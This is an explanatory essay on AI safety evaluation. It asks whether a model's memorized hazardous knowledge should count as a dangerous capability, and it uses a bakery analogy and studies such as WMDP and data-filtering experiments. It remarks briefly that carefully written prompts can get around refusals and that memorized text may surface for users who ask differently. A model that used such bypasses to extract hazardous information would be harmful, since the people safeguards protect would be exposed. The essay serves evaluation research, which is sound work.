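# When memorized hazardous knowledge should count as a dangerous capability

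## What are benchmark contamination and dangerous capability testing?

Benchmark contamination occurs when an AI model has been exposed to test questions, or to information that gives away their answers, and so can do well without the ability the test should measure. Dangerous capability testing checks whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone cause such harm if they could act on it. A model may do well on a test of hazardous knowledge because the information was in its training data, which raises questions about both contamination and dangerous capability.

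Suppose a language model correctly answers a question about one step of a hazardous laboratory procedure by repeating a journal article from its training data. A benchmark designer who found this out would remove the question, since a correct answer no longer shows that the model can reason about laboratory work. A security assessor might raise an alarm, because the model has memorized the step and may give it to anyone who asks. Both interpretations are valid, since the designer wants to measure reasoning and the assessor wants to find out what hazardous information people could get from the model.

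### How a model comes to store text

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in a text, and a program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more likely. After enough adjustments toward the same sequence, the model can generate it from the weights, without a separate copy of the document. Memorization is the storage in the weights of specific text or facts that the model can later reproduce.

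*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers know about when models memorize their training data. Repetition in the data drives memorization, and larger models memorize more. A model can also piece together a memorized text from passages that only partly overlap. Memorization is strongest in factual question answering, especially in larger models, while translation and reasoning tend to produce new text. Many tests of hazardous knowledge consist of factual questions, the kind of task where memorization is strongest.

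Models can memorize large amounts of text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, to reproduce two entire novels almost word for word.

### What the two kinds of test are for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score matters mainly as evidence of a wider ability, such as skill at mathematics. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and counted contamination among the factors that limit the conclusions a score can support.

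*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports an experiment in which researchers trained models of up to 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on web text mixed with copies of a mathematics benchmark called MATH. Performance rose with contamination, and even one copy of the test had an effect. The gains came from superficial memorization, with no sign that the models had become better at mathematics in general. Evaluators therefore look for a clean score, which is a model's score on items they believe it has neither seen in training nor looked up during the test.

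According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. To test for one, the tester has to specify who the actor is, what that person already has, and which obstacle the model removes. The usual measure is uplift, or how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a stated baseline such as internet search. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Uplift on paper may not carry over to the laboratory, however. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect on completing multistage bench work.

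Trials with people are slow, so developers also question the model directly. OpenAI's biological and chemical tests range from closed-ended knowledge questions to open-ended ones, in which the model must find and fix errors in a laboratory protocol. When hazardous knowledge is too sensitive to publish, test writers can use a proxy item, a harmless question that stands in for it. Subject experts wrote WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark made up of such items. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) stress that it measures factual knowledge related to biological risk, and that causing harm may require other abilities. They also found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A proxy score can therefore be too high for reasons unrelated to memory.

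The two kinds of test differ most in how their results are used. Benchmark scores are used to compare models, while dangerous capability results inform decisions about safeguards or release. Those decisions usually rely on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one such threshold at systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models at that level, the company plans automated filters against misuse, controls over which trusted users may bypass them, and tighter security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, at which the company's rules require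 safeguards even for use by its own staff. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such company policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Assessors working under these policies often have to act before they have proof. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated a new model as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. An assessor who cannot rule out a capability, meaning conclude from test results that the model lacks it, may have to proceed as if the model has it. Learning that the model merely memorized the answer would not obviously reassure that assessor.

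### Five types of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types. It counts a model's earlier access to information as contamination only when that access lets the model reach a score by some means other than the capability the score is cited to show.

The scheme then classifies information by when it arrived. Information that arrives in training can concern the test item, the source used to write it, the later event that settled the answer, or the general pattern that such items follow. Information that arrives during the test is the remaining type, whatever channel it came through. The table applies the scheme to an invented case in which a cookery school writes an exam to test whether AI models understand bread.

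| Type | What reaches the model | Example from the bread exam | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any form, including a paraphrase or translation | A student posts the exam and its answers on a forum, and a developer trains on the forum | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | The exam never leaves the school, but the training data includes the old cookbook behind question 12 | Track where items come from; write items that no single source answers |
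| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks the model to predict | The exam asks which loaf will win a contest, and the training data includes the winner's name | Ask about matters still open when the training data ends |
| Distributional | The pattern that many similar items share | A new question about scaling up a recipe follows a template common on the web, and the model fails once the numbers change | Alter the items in ways that should not matter, and compare scores |
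| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The model searches the web in mid-exam and finds the answer key | Cut off the network, clean the test environment, read the logs |

Keeping the test questions secret, the standard precaution, addresses only direct contamination. Acquired contamination occurs during an individual run of the test, so the test's author cannot rule it out in advance. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination and has found cases in hacking tests.

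The derivative type matters most for hazardous knowledge. Angulo and colleagues distinguish it from direct contamination by asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. Privacy would have kept a reworded copy of question 12 out of the training data, so that contamination is direct, but it would not have kept out the cookbook. They describe a test built on public evidence as "contaminated upon creation" and expect the problem throughout expert fields such as clinical genomics, law and cybersecurity, where someone must document the right answer publicly before a test writer can use it.

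Hazardous biology looks like another such field. Test writers can withhold their most sensitive questions or replace them with proxies, but they cannot withdraw the scientific literature behind those questions. So a model that knows something hazardous probably learned it from papers and manuals rather than from a leaked test.

An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford supports this. They took key terms from about 24,000 biology documents and searched a large body of training text for them. In the strictest version, they discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the discarded text. Models trained without it scored at about chance on WMDP-Bio questions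 when they had to rate each answer separately. Their scores fell less on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick up clues by comparing the options. Their knowledge of unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer.

The team also wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, so they could still read and use the information even though it was not stored in their weights. Because the filter removed a whole topic, the experiment cannot separate recall of particular passages from a broader understanding of the subject. It does show that source documents can supply most of what this kind of test measures.

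Whether that counts as contamination depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the cookery school wants to know whether a model understands dough, a correct answer to question 12 is poor evidence when the model recalled it from the cookbook. But if the school wants to know whether the model could give away a secret recipe, the question should detect recall, so there is no contamination under Angulo and colleagues' condition.

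### What outsiders can know about training data

Sorting a real result into one of these types usually requires knowing what the model trained on, and outsiders seldom do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of models that the company treats as "High" in biological and chemical risk, lists publicly available internet material, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate as sources of training data. The card for the later Astra model describes the training data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering. Neither description is detailed enough to show whether a particular journal article was included. Several developers have mentioned removing harmful material before training, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed,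 what method they used, or how they judged the result.

Outsiders can only infer what a model was trained on. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) investigated where commercial models had picked up passages from copyrighted books. About 61% of the passages it recovered did not appear in two large collections of web text, while 80 of the 81 books did appear in well-known collections of complete copies. The paper concludes that the models probably trained on whole books, and it calls the evidence circumstantial. Novels are relatively easy to trace because their wording is distinctive and long passages can be matched. A single fact from a laboratory manual is much harder to trace because a dozen papers may state it in different words.

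For this reason, Angulo and colleagues want anyone who publishes a score to be able to mark each type of contamination "unknown" and say whether outsiders could not verify it, nobody checked, or the developer knows but will not say. A tester working alone can investigate distributional and acquired contamination by altering the items and reading the logs. Investigating the direct, derivative and temporal types often requires access that only the developer has. Published reports rarely cover contamination in this much detail, and none of the 38 documents that Angulo and colleagues audited addressed all five types.

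When testers report that they detected no contamination, some may still have occurred, because a check can confirm a leak but can't rule one out. Searches for matching text will find a copied question but miss a document that contains the answer without sharing a sentence with the test. Even the developer, who has the training data, faces a similar difficulty, because the data may include hundreds of millions of documents and the relevant one may look nothing like the test.

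*Extracting books from production language models* also notes that attempts to make a model recite memorized text generally undercount what it has memorized. For one model in the study, changing the prompting strategy significantly altered how much text the researchers recovered. A benchmark score may therefore be more affected by contamination than the checks suggest, and a model that fails to produce a hazardous passage in a security test may still produce it for someone who asks differently.

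## Why does memorization undermine a general benchmark but not always a misuse test?

People use a general benchmark to learn about questions that are not in it. Someone who chooses a model by its score on a 500-problem mathematics test wants to know how it will do on their own problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The test score estimates the model's average score over that population, which is what Miller means by the underlying skill.

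Memorization undermines the inference from a model's benchmark score to its general ability. When a question and its answer were both in the training data, the model can answer correctly by recall, so its success is no evidence about any other question. The leaked question no longer resembles a random draw, because it belongs to a small, unusual group whose answers the model has already seen. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that scores then overstate ability, and that apparent progress on the benchmark increasingly diverges from real progress in the skill.

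A misuse test is a dangerous capability test that measures what a malicious user could obtain from the model. Suppose one item asks for a step in a hazardous procedure. A user who asks for that step receives the same words whether the model worked them out or recalled them from a manual. Memorization undermines the inference from tested questions to untested ones, but the assessor does not need that inference here because the answer is itself harmful.

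The same reasoning explains why Angulo and colleagues tie contamination to the ability being claimed. They illustrate the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other from an answer key. An examiner testing understanding of the subject should discard the second student's score, but one who suspects that someone is selling the answers should take more interest in that student than in the first.

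The argument assumes that the model recalls the information itself. A model that has memorized only "question 12: C" gets the question right but has nothing useful to tell an attacker. The argument also assumes that the model will answer. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, warns that knowledge scores alone overstate risk because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to share them. But a model can refuse to give reasoned answers as well as recalled ones, so the possibility of refusal is no reason to treat memorized knowledge as safer than reasoning.

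### A test with 40 leaked questions

Suppose an assessor gives a model 100 questions about baking, 40 of which leaked into its training data. The model correctly answers 38 of the 40 leaked questions (95%) and 36 of the other 60 (60%), so it scores 74% overall.

If the questions are a sample of what a competent baker knows, the best estimate for a new question is 60%. The leak added 14 points, which is the leaked share of the test (40%) times the gap between the two scores (35 points).

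The clean score is also less certain than the overall score appears to be. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For the 60 clean questions, this is 6.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 72%. An assessor who did not know about the leak would apply the formula to all 100 questions, get a standard error of 4.4 points, and report a narrower interval of about 65% to 83%, which excludes the better estimate of 60%.

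Even the 60% is a good estimate only if the clean questions are about as hard as the leaked ones. Leaked questions may be easier, since basic facts appear in more places. If the model would have answered 80% of the leaked questions correctly without the leak, it would have scored 68% on the full test, so 60% would be too low.

The 60% score estimates the model's accuracy on unseen questions of this kind, but it doesn't necessarily measure reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern.

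Suppose instead that the 100 questions cover every detail of a bakery's secret recipe, and that a rival wants to copy the loaf. The rival needs only those 100 details. The model can supply 74 of them, so 74% is the right figure. An assessor who excluded the leaked questions would be ignoring 38 details that the rival can get by asking the model.

Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions the tester sampled and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answers. When the questions cover the whole recipe, there is no sampling of questions, so only the variance from the model's answers remains. The assessor can reduce that variance by asking each question several times.

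NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) names the two quantities. According to the news site Executive Gov, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. In the baking example, 74% is the benchmark accuracy under both readings, but benchmark accuracy is the relevant measure only in the case of the rival with the secret recipe.

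The 74% is the share of details the rival receives, not the rival's chance of success. If one of the 26 missing details is the flour, the loaf may fail. Success also depends on skill, since a professional baker might guess most of the missing details and a beginner with all 100 might still burn the crust. The 74% also doesn't show whether the rival could have found the same details with a search engine.

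### When the questions are only a sample

Most tests fall between these two readings, because the harmful information is larger than the test but not unlimited. Suppose the secret recipe has 200 details and the assessor tested 100 of them. If the leak affected only the 40 test questions, the model should get about 60% of the untested details right. Adding those 60 details to the 74 it got right on the test gives 134, or 67% of the recipe. With 1,000 details the figure falls to 61.4%, and it approaches the clean score of 60% for longer recipes. Leaked answers still count as information the model can reveal, but they make up a smaller share of what the attacker needs as the recipe grows.

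That calculation applies when the test questions themselves leak, but the answer can be different for a derivative leak, in which the training data includes the documents behind the questions. Suppose the training data included pages from the bakery's notebook covering 40% of the recipe's 1,000 details, and the assessor chose the 100 test questions at random. The model would then have memorized about 40% of the untested details as well, and it should get about 74% of the whole recipe right. The overall score generalizes because the model is no more likely to have memorized a tested detail than an untested one.

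An assessor needs to know whether the training data contained the test itself or only source material on the subject. If it contained the test, the tested facts no longer represent what the model knows about the subject, but if it contained only source material, they may still do so, provided that the test writers did not favor the parts that were in the training data.

Some misuse tests sample a skill, and leaked questions undermine these tests just as they undermine a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's questions about faulty laboratory protocols are an example. A harmless equivalent would be an exam that describes 50 failed loaves of bread and asks what went wrong with each. A model that had memorized the 50 diagnoses would get full marks, but those diagnoses wouldn't help a beginner whose loaf failed for a different reason. The assessor cares about the 50 loaves only as examples of what can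 go wrong, so the clean score is the one to use.

### When the questions stand in for the hazard

Proxy items are a harder case for the argument. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. The initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the biology questions make up the WMDP-Bio test that O'Brien and colleagues used in their filtering experiment. Li and colleagues wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge and a way to test unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact.

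A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues asked experts to write questions about precursors, neighbors or components of hazardous knowledge. For the secret loaf, a precursor question might ask how bakers keep a sourdough starter alive. A neighbor question might ask about a similar loaf with a published recipe, and a component question might ask how to make the glaze.

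Experts then flagged any questions they thought sensitive, and the team immediately removed them. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The remaining biology questions cover areas where the team thought publication was unlikely to add significant risk.

Reciting the answers to WMDP therefore harms almost nobody. Component questions come closest to an exception because they cover pieces of the hazardous knowledge itself, but the filter was meant to remove the dangerous pieces. A high score is worrying only because a model that earns one probably knows other, more dangerous things. That inference is unreliable if the score is high because the model trained on a copy of WMDP. Leaked WMDP questions inflate the estimate of hazardous knowledge just as leaked algebra problems inflate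 an estimate of mathematical skill.

Li and colleagues checked whether scores on their public biology questions indicate knowledge of more sensitive material. While writing the questions, they had set aside 122 that contained sensitive information and kept them private. They tested two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets before and after unlearning. Both times, each model had similar accuracy on the public and private questions. In this version of the experiment, unlearning cut Zephyr-7B's score on the public questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its score on the private questions also fell.

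This is decent evidence that the proxy works on models that have not seen WMDP, though it comes from only two models. Both date from 2023, before the benchmark's release, so they had not trained on the published test. A model that had trained on the public questions might score 95% on them and no better than before on the private ones. Such a gap would be strong evidence of a direct leak, and anyone with access to the private set could look for it.

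Li and colleagues list memorization among the benchmark's limitations because a model that has memorized key biological concepts may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands them. They add that memorized facts may be over-represented in the biology questions, since many came from open-access papers that were probably in the training data.

Whether a model understands a concept or has only memorized it matters for a claim about its reasoning, but much less for a claim about what facts it could pass on. Over-representation matters for both claims. If test writers draw on the same open-access papers that models train on, the test will tend to cover the part of the field that models know best. A model could then score 80% while knowing much less about procedures that are unpublished or appear only in subscription journals.

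Still, learning from the source papers is better evidence of danger than learning from the test. A biology paper contains far more than the one fact a question writer took from it, and the rest may be closer to the hazard. The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is consistent with this, since WMDP-Bio scores fell when the training data left the topic out. An assessor who discovers that a model was trained on the papers behind WMDP has learned where its knowledge came from, but has little reason to think the knowledge is absent.

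Even without leaked questions, a low WMDP score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. They suggest using a high score as a trigger for closer testing by biosecurity experts. A leak would trigger that testing too often, which would waste the experts' time but be less dangerous than failing to trigger it when it was needed.

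### Does a model that recites have a capability?

Someone might object that reciting a memorized answer is not a capability, which is what a dangerous capability test is supposed to measure. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

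The quotation marks are there because Harding and Sharadin do not assume that models have intentions. In their sense, a model tries to do a task when doing that task is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing this by changing the input. If the model is doing the task, its output should change when, and only when, the change to the input matters to the task.

Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question. If a tester asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer. But if the tester changes 23 to 24, it still outputs 57, so it was not adding. Harding and Sharadin argue that this kind of coincidental success is no evidence of a capability.

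They treat memorization the same way. They imagine a man named Kevin who correctly sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries, but only because he has seen them all before and memorized their labels. His perfect record shows that he can recognize these vases but not that he can detect a forgery, and he would be no use with a vase he had never seen.

The account gives the same result as the statistics when applied to the baking exam. Suppose a leaked question asks how long a dough should rise at 24°C. A tester changes the temperature to 18°C, and the model repeats the memorized time, so it was not working out how dough behaves. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, the tester discards such answers and judges the model on the rest. If the model repeats memorized answers to all 40 leaked questions, the tester is left with 60 questions and a score of 60%. They also warn that the evidence gets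 weaker as the tester discards more answers.

The result is different if the capability is disclosing the bakery's secret recipe. The relevant change is now a request for a different detail. The model gives the rising time when asked for it, and the oven temperature when asked for that. If it also gives the same answers when the tester rewords the questions, it passes both parts of the test. Recall doesn't make its success a coincidence here, because the tester is looking for the ability to retrieve the right detail on request.

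Harding and Sharadin's account is therefore compatible with treating memorized information as dangerous. But it requires the assessor to specify which capability the test is meant to measure, as does Angulo and colleagues' definition of contamination. Understanding biology and being able to state the steps of a particular procedure are different capabilities, and a model may be able to state the steps without understanding the biology. A model that can produce a detail only when given the exact wording of a leaked question would have neither capability.

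Harding and Sharadin allow that memorization can be enough for the more general claim if it is extensive enough. In a footnote, they say that if Kevin had memorized every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. If he had memorized only some of them, he could still work for an auctioneer who only handled vases he had seen. Similarly, they say that a contaminated model lacks the general ability but has a more specific one in any setting where every question is one it has already seen.

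The rival who needs only the 100 tested details is in such a setting, but an attacker whose project runs into undocumented problems is not. The philosophical account and the baking arithmetic therefore both imply that the overall score is the right one to use when the model has memorized everything the user needs, and that it is misleading when the user needs more.

Harding and Sharadin also think that the standard of reliability should depend on the capability. A single success proves little for most tasks, but for some harmful ones, such as producing hate speech, they say we may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model does it. By that standard, even the 60% score on the baking exam might be too high to be reassuring if the questions were about something harmful.

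### What the model can do and what the user can do

A larger gap between capability and risk comes from the person using the model. Harding and Sharadin distinguish claims about what a model can do from claims about what a person can do with its help. For example, a particular model might be unable to create malware (harmful software) even though inexperienced programmers can create malware using it. Harding and Sharadin leave the relation between the two kinds of claim to other work.

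Misuse tests are about what the user can do, which is the main reason "it only memorized the answer" is a weak defense. If the rival baker has worked out everything about the secret loaf except the oven temperature, a model that has memorized that number completes the recipe even if it knows nothing else about bread, because the rival supplies the understanding. Li and colleagues' point that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine its knowledge is reassuring only if the user cannot combine it either.

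Conversely, a model can have a capability that the user cannot access. Harding and Sharadin consider a model behind a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful answer before the user sees it. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. In their view, training a model to refuse has a similar effect, since it mostly makes the model less likely to try and leaves the underlying ability in place. Users can sometimes get around the refusals with carefully written prompts.

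This is why *FUSE* scores knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harmfulness of answers separately, and does not combine them into one number. A memorized fact counts toward knowledge, but whether it reaches the user depends on the model's resistance. A developer arguing that the fact poses little risk would do better to give evidence about the model's resistance than about where the model learned the fact.

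### Lookup tables

The extreme case of memorization is a lookup table, which pairs each input with an output. A system that uses one retrieves its answers instead of computing them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. Every answer in it is correct, but the table has no entry for 13 × 12.

Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply for every stage of a conversation and looks up what to say next. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that many philosophers deny such a machine would be intelligent, because they think intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

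Whether a lookup table has a capability depends partly on the definition of the word. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as behavior that stays well above a baseline across a whole range of questions and survives small changes in wording. A table containing only the exact questions on a test would not meet that definition, but one with entries for every likely wording would. Harding and Sharadin's remark about memorizing every vase suggests that they too might accept a large enough table.

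Whether a system that only looks up answers is intelligent matters little for judging risk. A printed weapons manual is close to being a lookup table. Nobody thinks it is intelligent or has capabilities, but governments still have reason to keep it locked up, because what a reader can do with it depends on what it contains. Blockhead, the hypothetical machine that finds all its replies in a table, would be just as dangerous as an intelligent adviser in the hands of someone whose questions were all in that table.

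How a model produces its answers helps predict what it will do next. A model that only recites memorized answers could be enough for an attacker who follows a well-documented procedure and meets only well-documented problems. An attacker who tries something new, or whose equipment fails in an unusual way, needs a model that can work out answers it hasn't memorized. The danger from a model that only recites is therefore limited by what it has stored. An assessor who could list everything it had stored would know the worst it could do, but in practice nobody can make such a list for a large commercial model.

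Real models are not pure lookup tables. *Representation in large language models* accepts that they sometimes retrieve stored answers, but describes experiments in which retrieval is a poor explanation. In one, researchers trained a small model on millions of games of Othello, a board game, without giving it the rules. They then retrained it with a quarter of the possible lines of play missing from the data. When tested on ordinary games, including positions of the kind it had never seen, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of remembered games could not have done.

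Retrieval can also be more flexible than the multiplication table suggests. The same paper describes a simple translation program that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. The program has never seen the word "kitty", but "kitty" shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the program gives the French word for kitten. The paper argues that such a system already uses a learned representation of its inputs and is no longer just a table. Whether or not it counts as a table, a user who asks a slightly unexpected question may still get a useful answer.

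An assessor who finds that a model recited 40 answers should therefore be slow to conclude that it recites everything. In the baking example, the model also correctly answered 36 questions it had not seen. Those answers are the best evidence of what it would do for a user whose problem is not in the training data, and the leak does not weaken that evidence.

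## When does memorized text amount to knowledge that someone could use?

A model that has memorized training data may have stored anything from the letter of a multiple-choice answer to a complete set of instructions. These can all earn the same mark on a test, but they differ greatly in how much they would help a malicious user. An assessor who learns that a model memorized the answer to a hazardous question still has to find out what it stored and whether anyone could act on it.

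### Four things a model might have stored

Suppose the recipe for the bakery's secret loaf has 20 steps. One exam question is "How long should the dough rise at 24°C?", with the options (A) 2 hours, (B) 3 hours, (C) 4 hours and (D) 6 hours. The correct answer is C.

A model may have memorized only that the answer to a multiple-choice question on a baking exam is C. It would get the question right, but the letter would be no use to a rival baker who wants to know the rising time and has never seen the exam. If the school shuffled the options, the model would get the question wrong.

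An isolated fact, such as "4 hours at 24°C", is more useful, but how useful depends on what the rival already has. It completes the recipe for a rival who has the other 19 steps but is almost useless to one who has only flour. The fact also holds only under conditions that it leaves out, such as how much starter is in the dough.

A full procedure gives the rival all 20 steps in order, with quantities, so the rival no longer has to find the pieces, arrange them or notice that one is missing. A model could answer 20 separate questions about the recipe correctly and still add the salt at the wrong stage when asked for the whole thing, so a test of isolated questions can't show that a model has the procedure. The procedure's value depends on how accurately the model recalls it and how closely the rival's kitchen resembles the bakery's.

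A method works in cases the recipe doesn't cover. Suppose the bakery's rule is that the rising time doubles for every 6°C drop in temperature. A model that can apply this rule will give a rival with an 18°C kitchen a rising time of 8 hours, although 18°C isn't in the recipe. The model may well have memorized the rule from a textbook, so knowing that something was memorized isn't enough to determine whether it will work in new situations.

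A model may know only the procedure or only the method. One model may recite every step of a bakery's bread recipe but be unable to adapt any of them. Another may understand baking in general, including temperature, but not know the bakery's quantities. A professional baker would get more from the model that recites the recipe, while a beginner might need both the procedure and the method. An assessor therefore learns more by testing the two separately than by giving one score for knowledge of bread.

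### Six ways to change the question

A tester can often work out what a model has stored by changing the question and checking whether the answer is still right. The table applies six such checks to the rising time.

| Check | What the tester asks | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | "My kitchen is at 24°C. When is the dough ready to shape?" | The model has stored more than the exam's wording | The model may need the original wording, or the new wording may be unclear |
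| Replace the correct option | The options are now 2 hours, 3 hours, 6 hours and "none of the others" | The model did not rely on the letter or on recognizing the right option | Very little, since models may avoid "none of the others" out of habit |
| Ask for a free-text answer | The same question without options | A user who has no list of options can get the fact | The model may have recognized the answer or guessed it from the options |
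| Ask from the opposite direction | "Which stage takes 4 hours at 24°C?" | The model can find the fact from either end | The model may still give the fact to a user who asks the usual way |
| Change the materials | "My kitchen is at 18°C. How long should I wait?" | The model can apply a method, or has memorized this case too | The procedure may help only a user who can follow it exactly |
| Describe a failed step | "It's been 4 hours and the dough hasn't risen. What now?" | The model can help a user recover from this fault | A user who meets this fault would need help from elsewhere |

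A benchmark designer who wants to measure understanding cares most about questions that change the materials or describe a failed step, while a security assessor starts with reworded and free-text questions. Those show whether a user could get the information at all. A model that repeats "4 hours", the time for an 18°C kitchen, is still useful to a rival whose kitchen is at 24°C.

Another useful check is to reverse the question, for example by giving a rising time and asking which dough it belongs to. During training, a model predicts text in the order it was written, so if the dough always comes before the rising time, the model only practices going from the dough to the time. Failing this check is only mildly reassuring, since most users would ask in the usual direction.

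Passing a test can also be misleading, because a good answer about a common fault may be recalled. Cookbooks, for example, often explain what to do with dough that won't rise. A tester who wants evidence of more than recall needs to ask about a combination of conditions that nobody is likely to have written about, such as an unusual flour in a cold kitchen with half the normal amount of starter.

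### Evidence on rewording and changed options

Most of the evidence on these checks comes from general benchmarks. In *PertEval*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested six models on questions from four subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They had a language model reword the questions one sentence at a time. They also reversed the options, altered the punctuation of the labels, replaced A to D with other letters, turned each question into a set of true-or-false judgments, and put the options before the question. After combining all the changes, they concluded that the original questions had overstated GPT-4's knowledge by 25.8 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo answered only 55.5% of the questions correctly in both their original and altered forms.

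Much of that 25.8-point fall probably had little to do with which facts the model had stored. Rewording alone lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 6.6 points and the six models' scores by an average of 4.1. Putting the options before the question lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 11.2 points and the six models' scores by an average of 16.4, although it removes no information. Someone who wants to know the rising time asks for it without seeing a list of options. For a misuse test, the 6.6-point drop is therefore a better guide than the 25.8-point fall to how much knowledge depended on the exam's wording.

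Even the 6.6 points may be too high, because rewording can damage a question. Li, Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how well the changes preserved the knowledge being tested, and the mathematics questions scored between 3.6 and 3.9, just under their borderline of 4. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo's main new error was to choose a wrong option alongside the right one. In the bread example, the model would answer "4 hours or 6 hours", and the rival would have to bake two loaves to test both times. The models are old, but a tester today who combines several changes would have the same difficulty telling which one caused the fall.

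In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) changed only the correct option in each multiple-choice question, replacing it with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. They tested more than a dozen models in English and Spanish on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from a private set of Spanish university entrance exams. In relative terms, accuracy fell by an average of 57% on the English MMLU questions and 50% on the private ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 86% to 40% on MMLU in English, a relative fall of 53%. Accuracy fell less for two models trained to reason step by step, from 89% to 65% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 72% to 60% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models trained in the same way may therefore cope better with the change.

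The paper interprets these drops as a sign that models answer from memory rather than by reasoning. I think they are weaker evidence of this than the paper suggests.

The results support a weaker conclusion, that leaked questions may explain a small part of the fall in scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it was avoiding the new option, "none of the others". According to the paper, that option is usually wrong in exams, so a model could have learned in training to avoid it. The private questions had never been published, so a leak is unlikely to explain the 50% fall on them. The fall on MMLU was 7 points larger, which could be an effect of leaked questions, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways as well.

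Sánchez Salido and colleagues also cite larger falls in accuracy on questions in their original language as evidence of contamination, but their averages show slightly larger falls on the translated questions. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in the Spanish translation. On the entrance exams, it fell by 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in the English translation.

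The check has another limitation in a misuse test. A model that has memorized "4 hours" can pass by recall alone, because that fact is enough to reject 2, 3 and 6 hours. A pass therefore shows that the model hasn't merely memorized the letter of the correct option, but not whether it recalled the fact or knows a method for working it out. Failure is also poor evidence of safety, because a model that fails might still answer "4 hours" when asked the question without options.

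### Free-text answers and long passages

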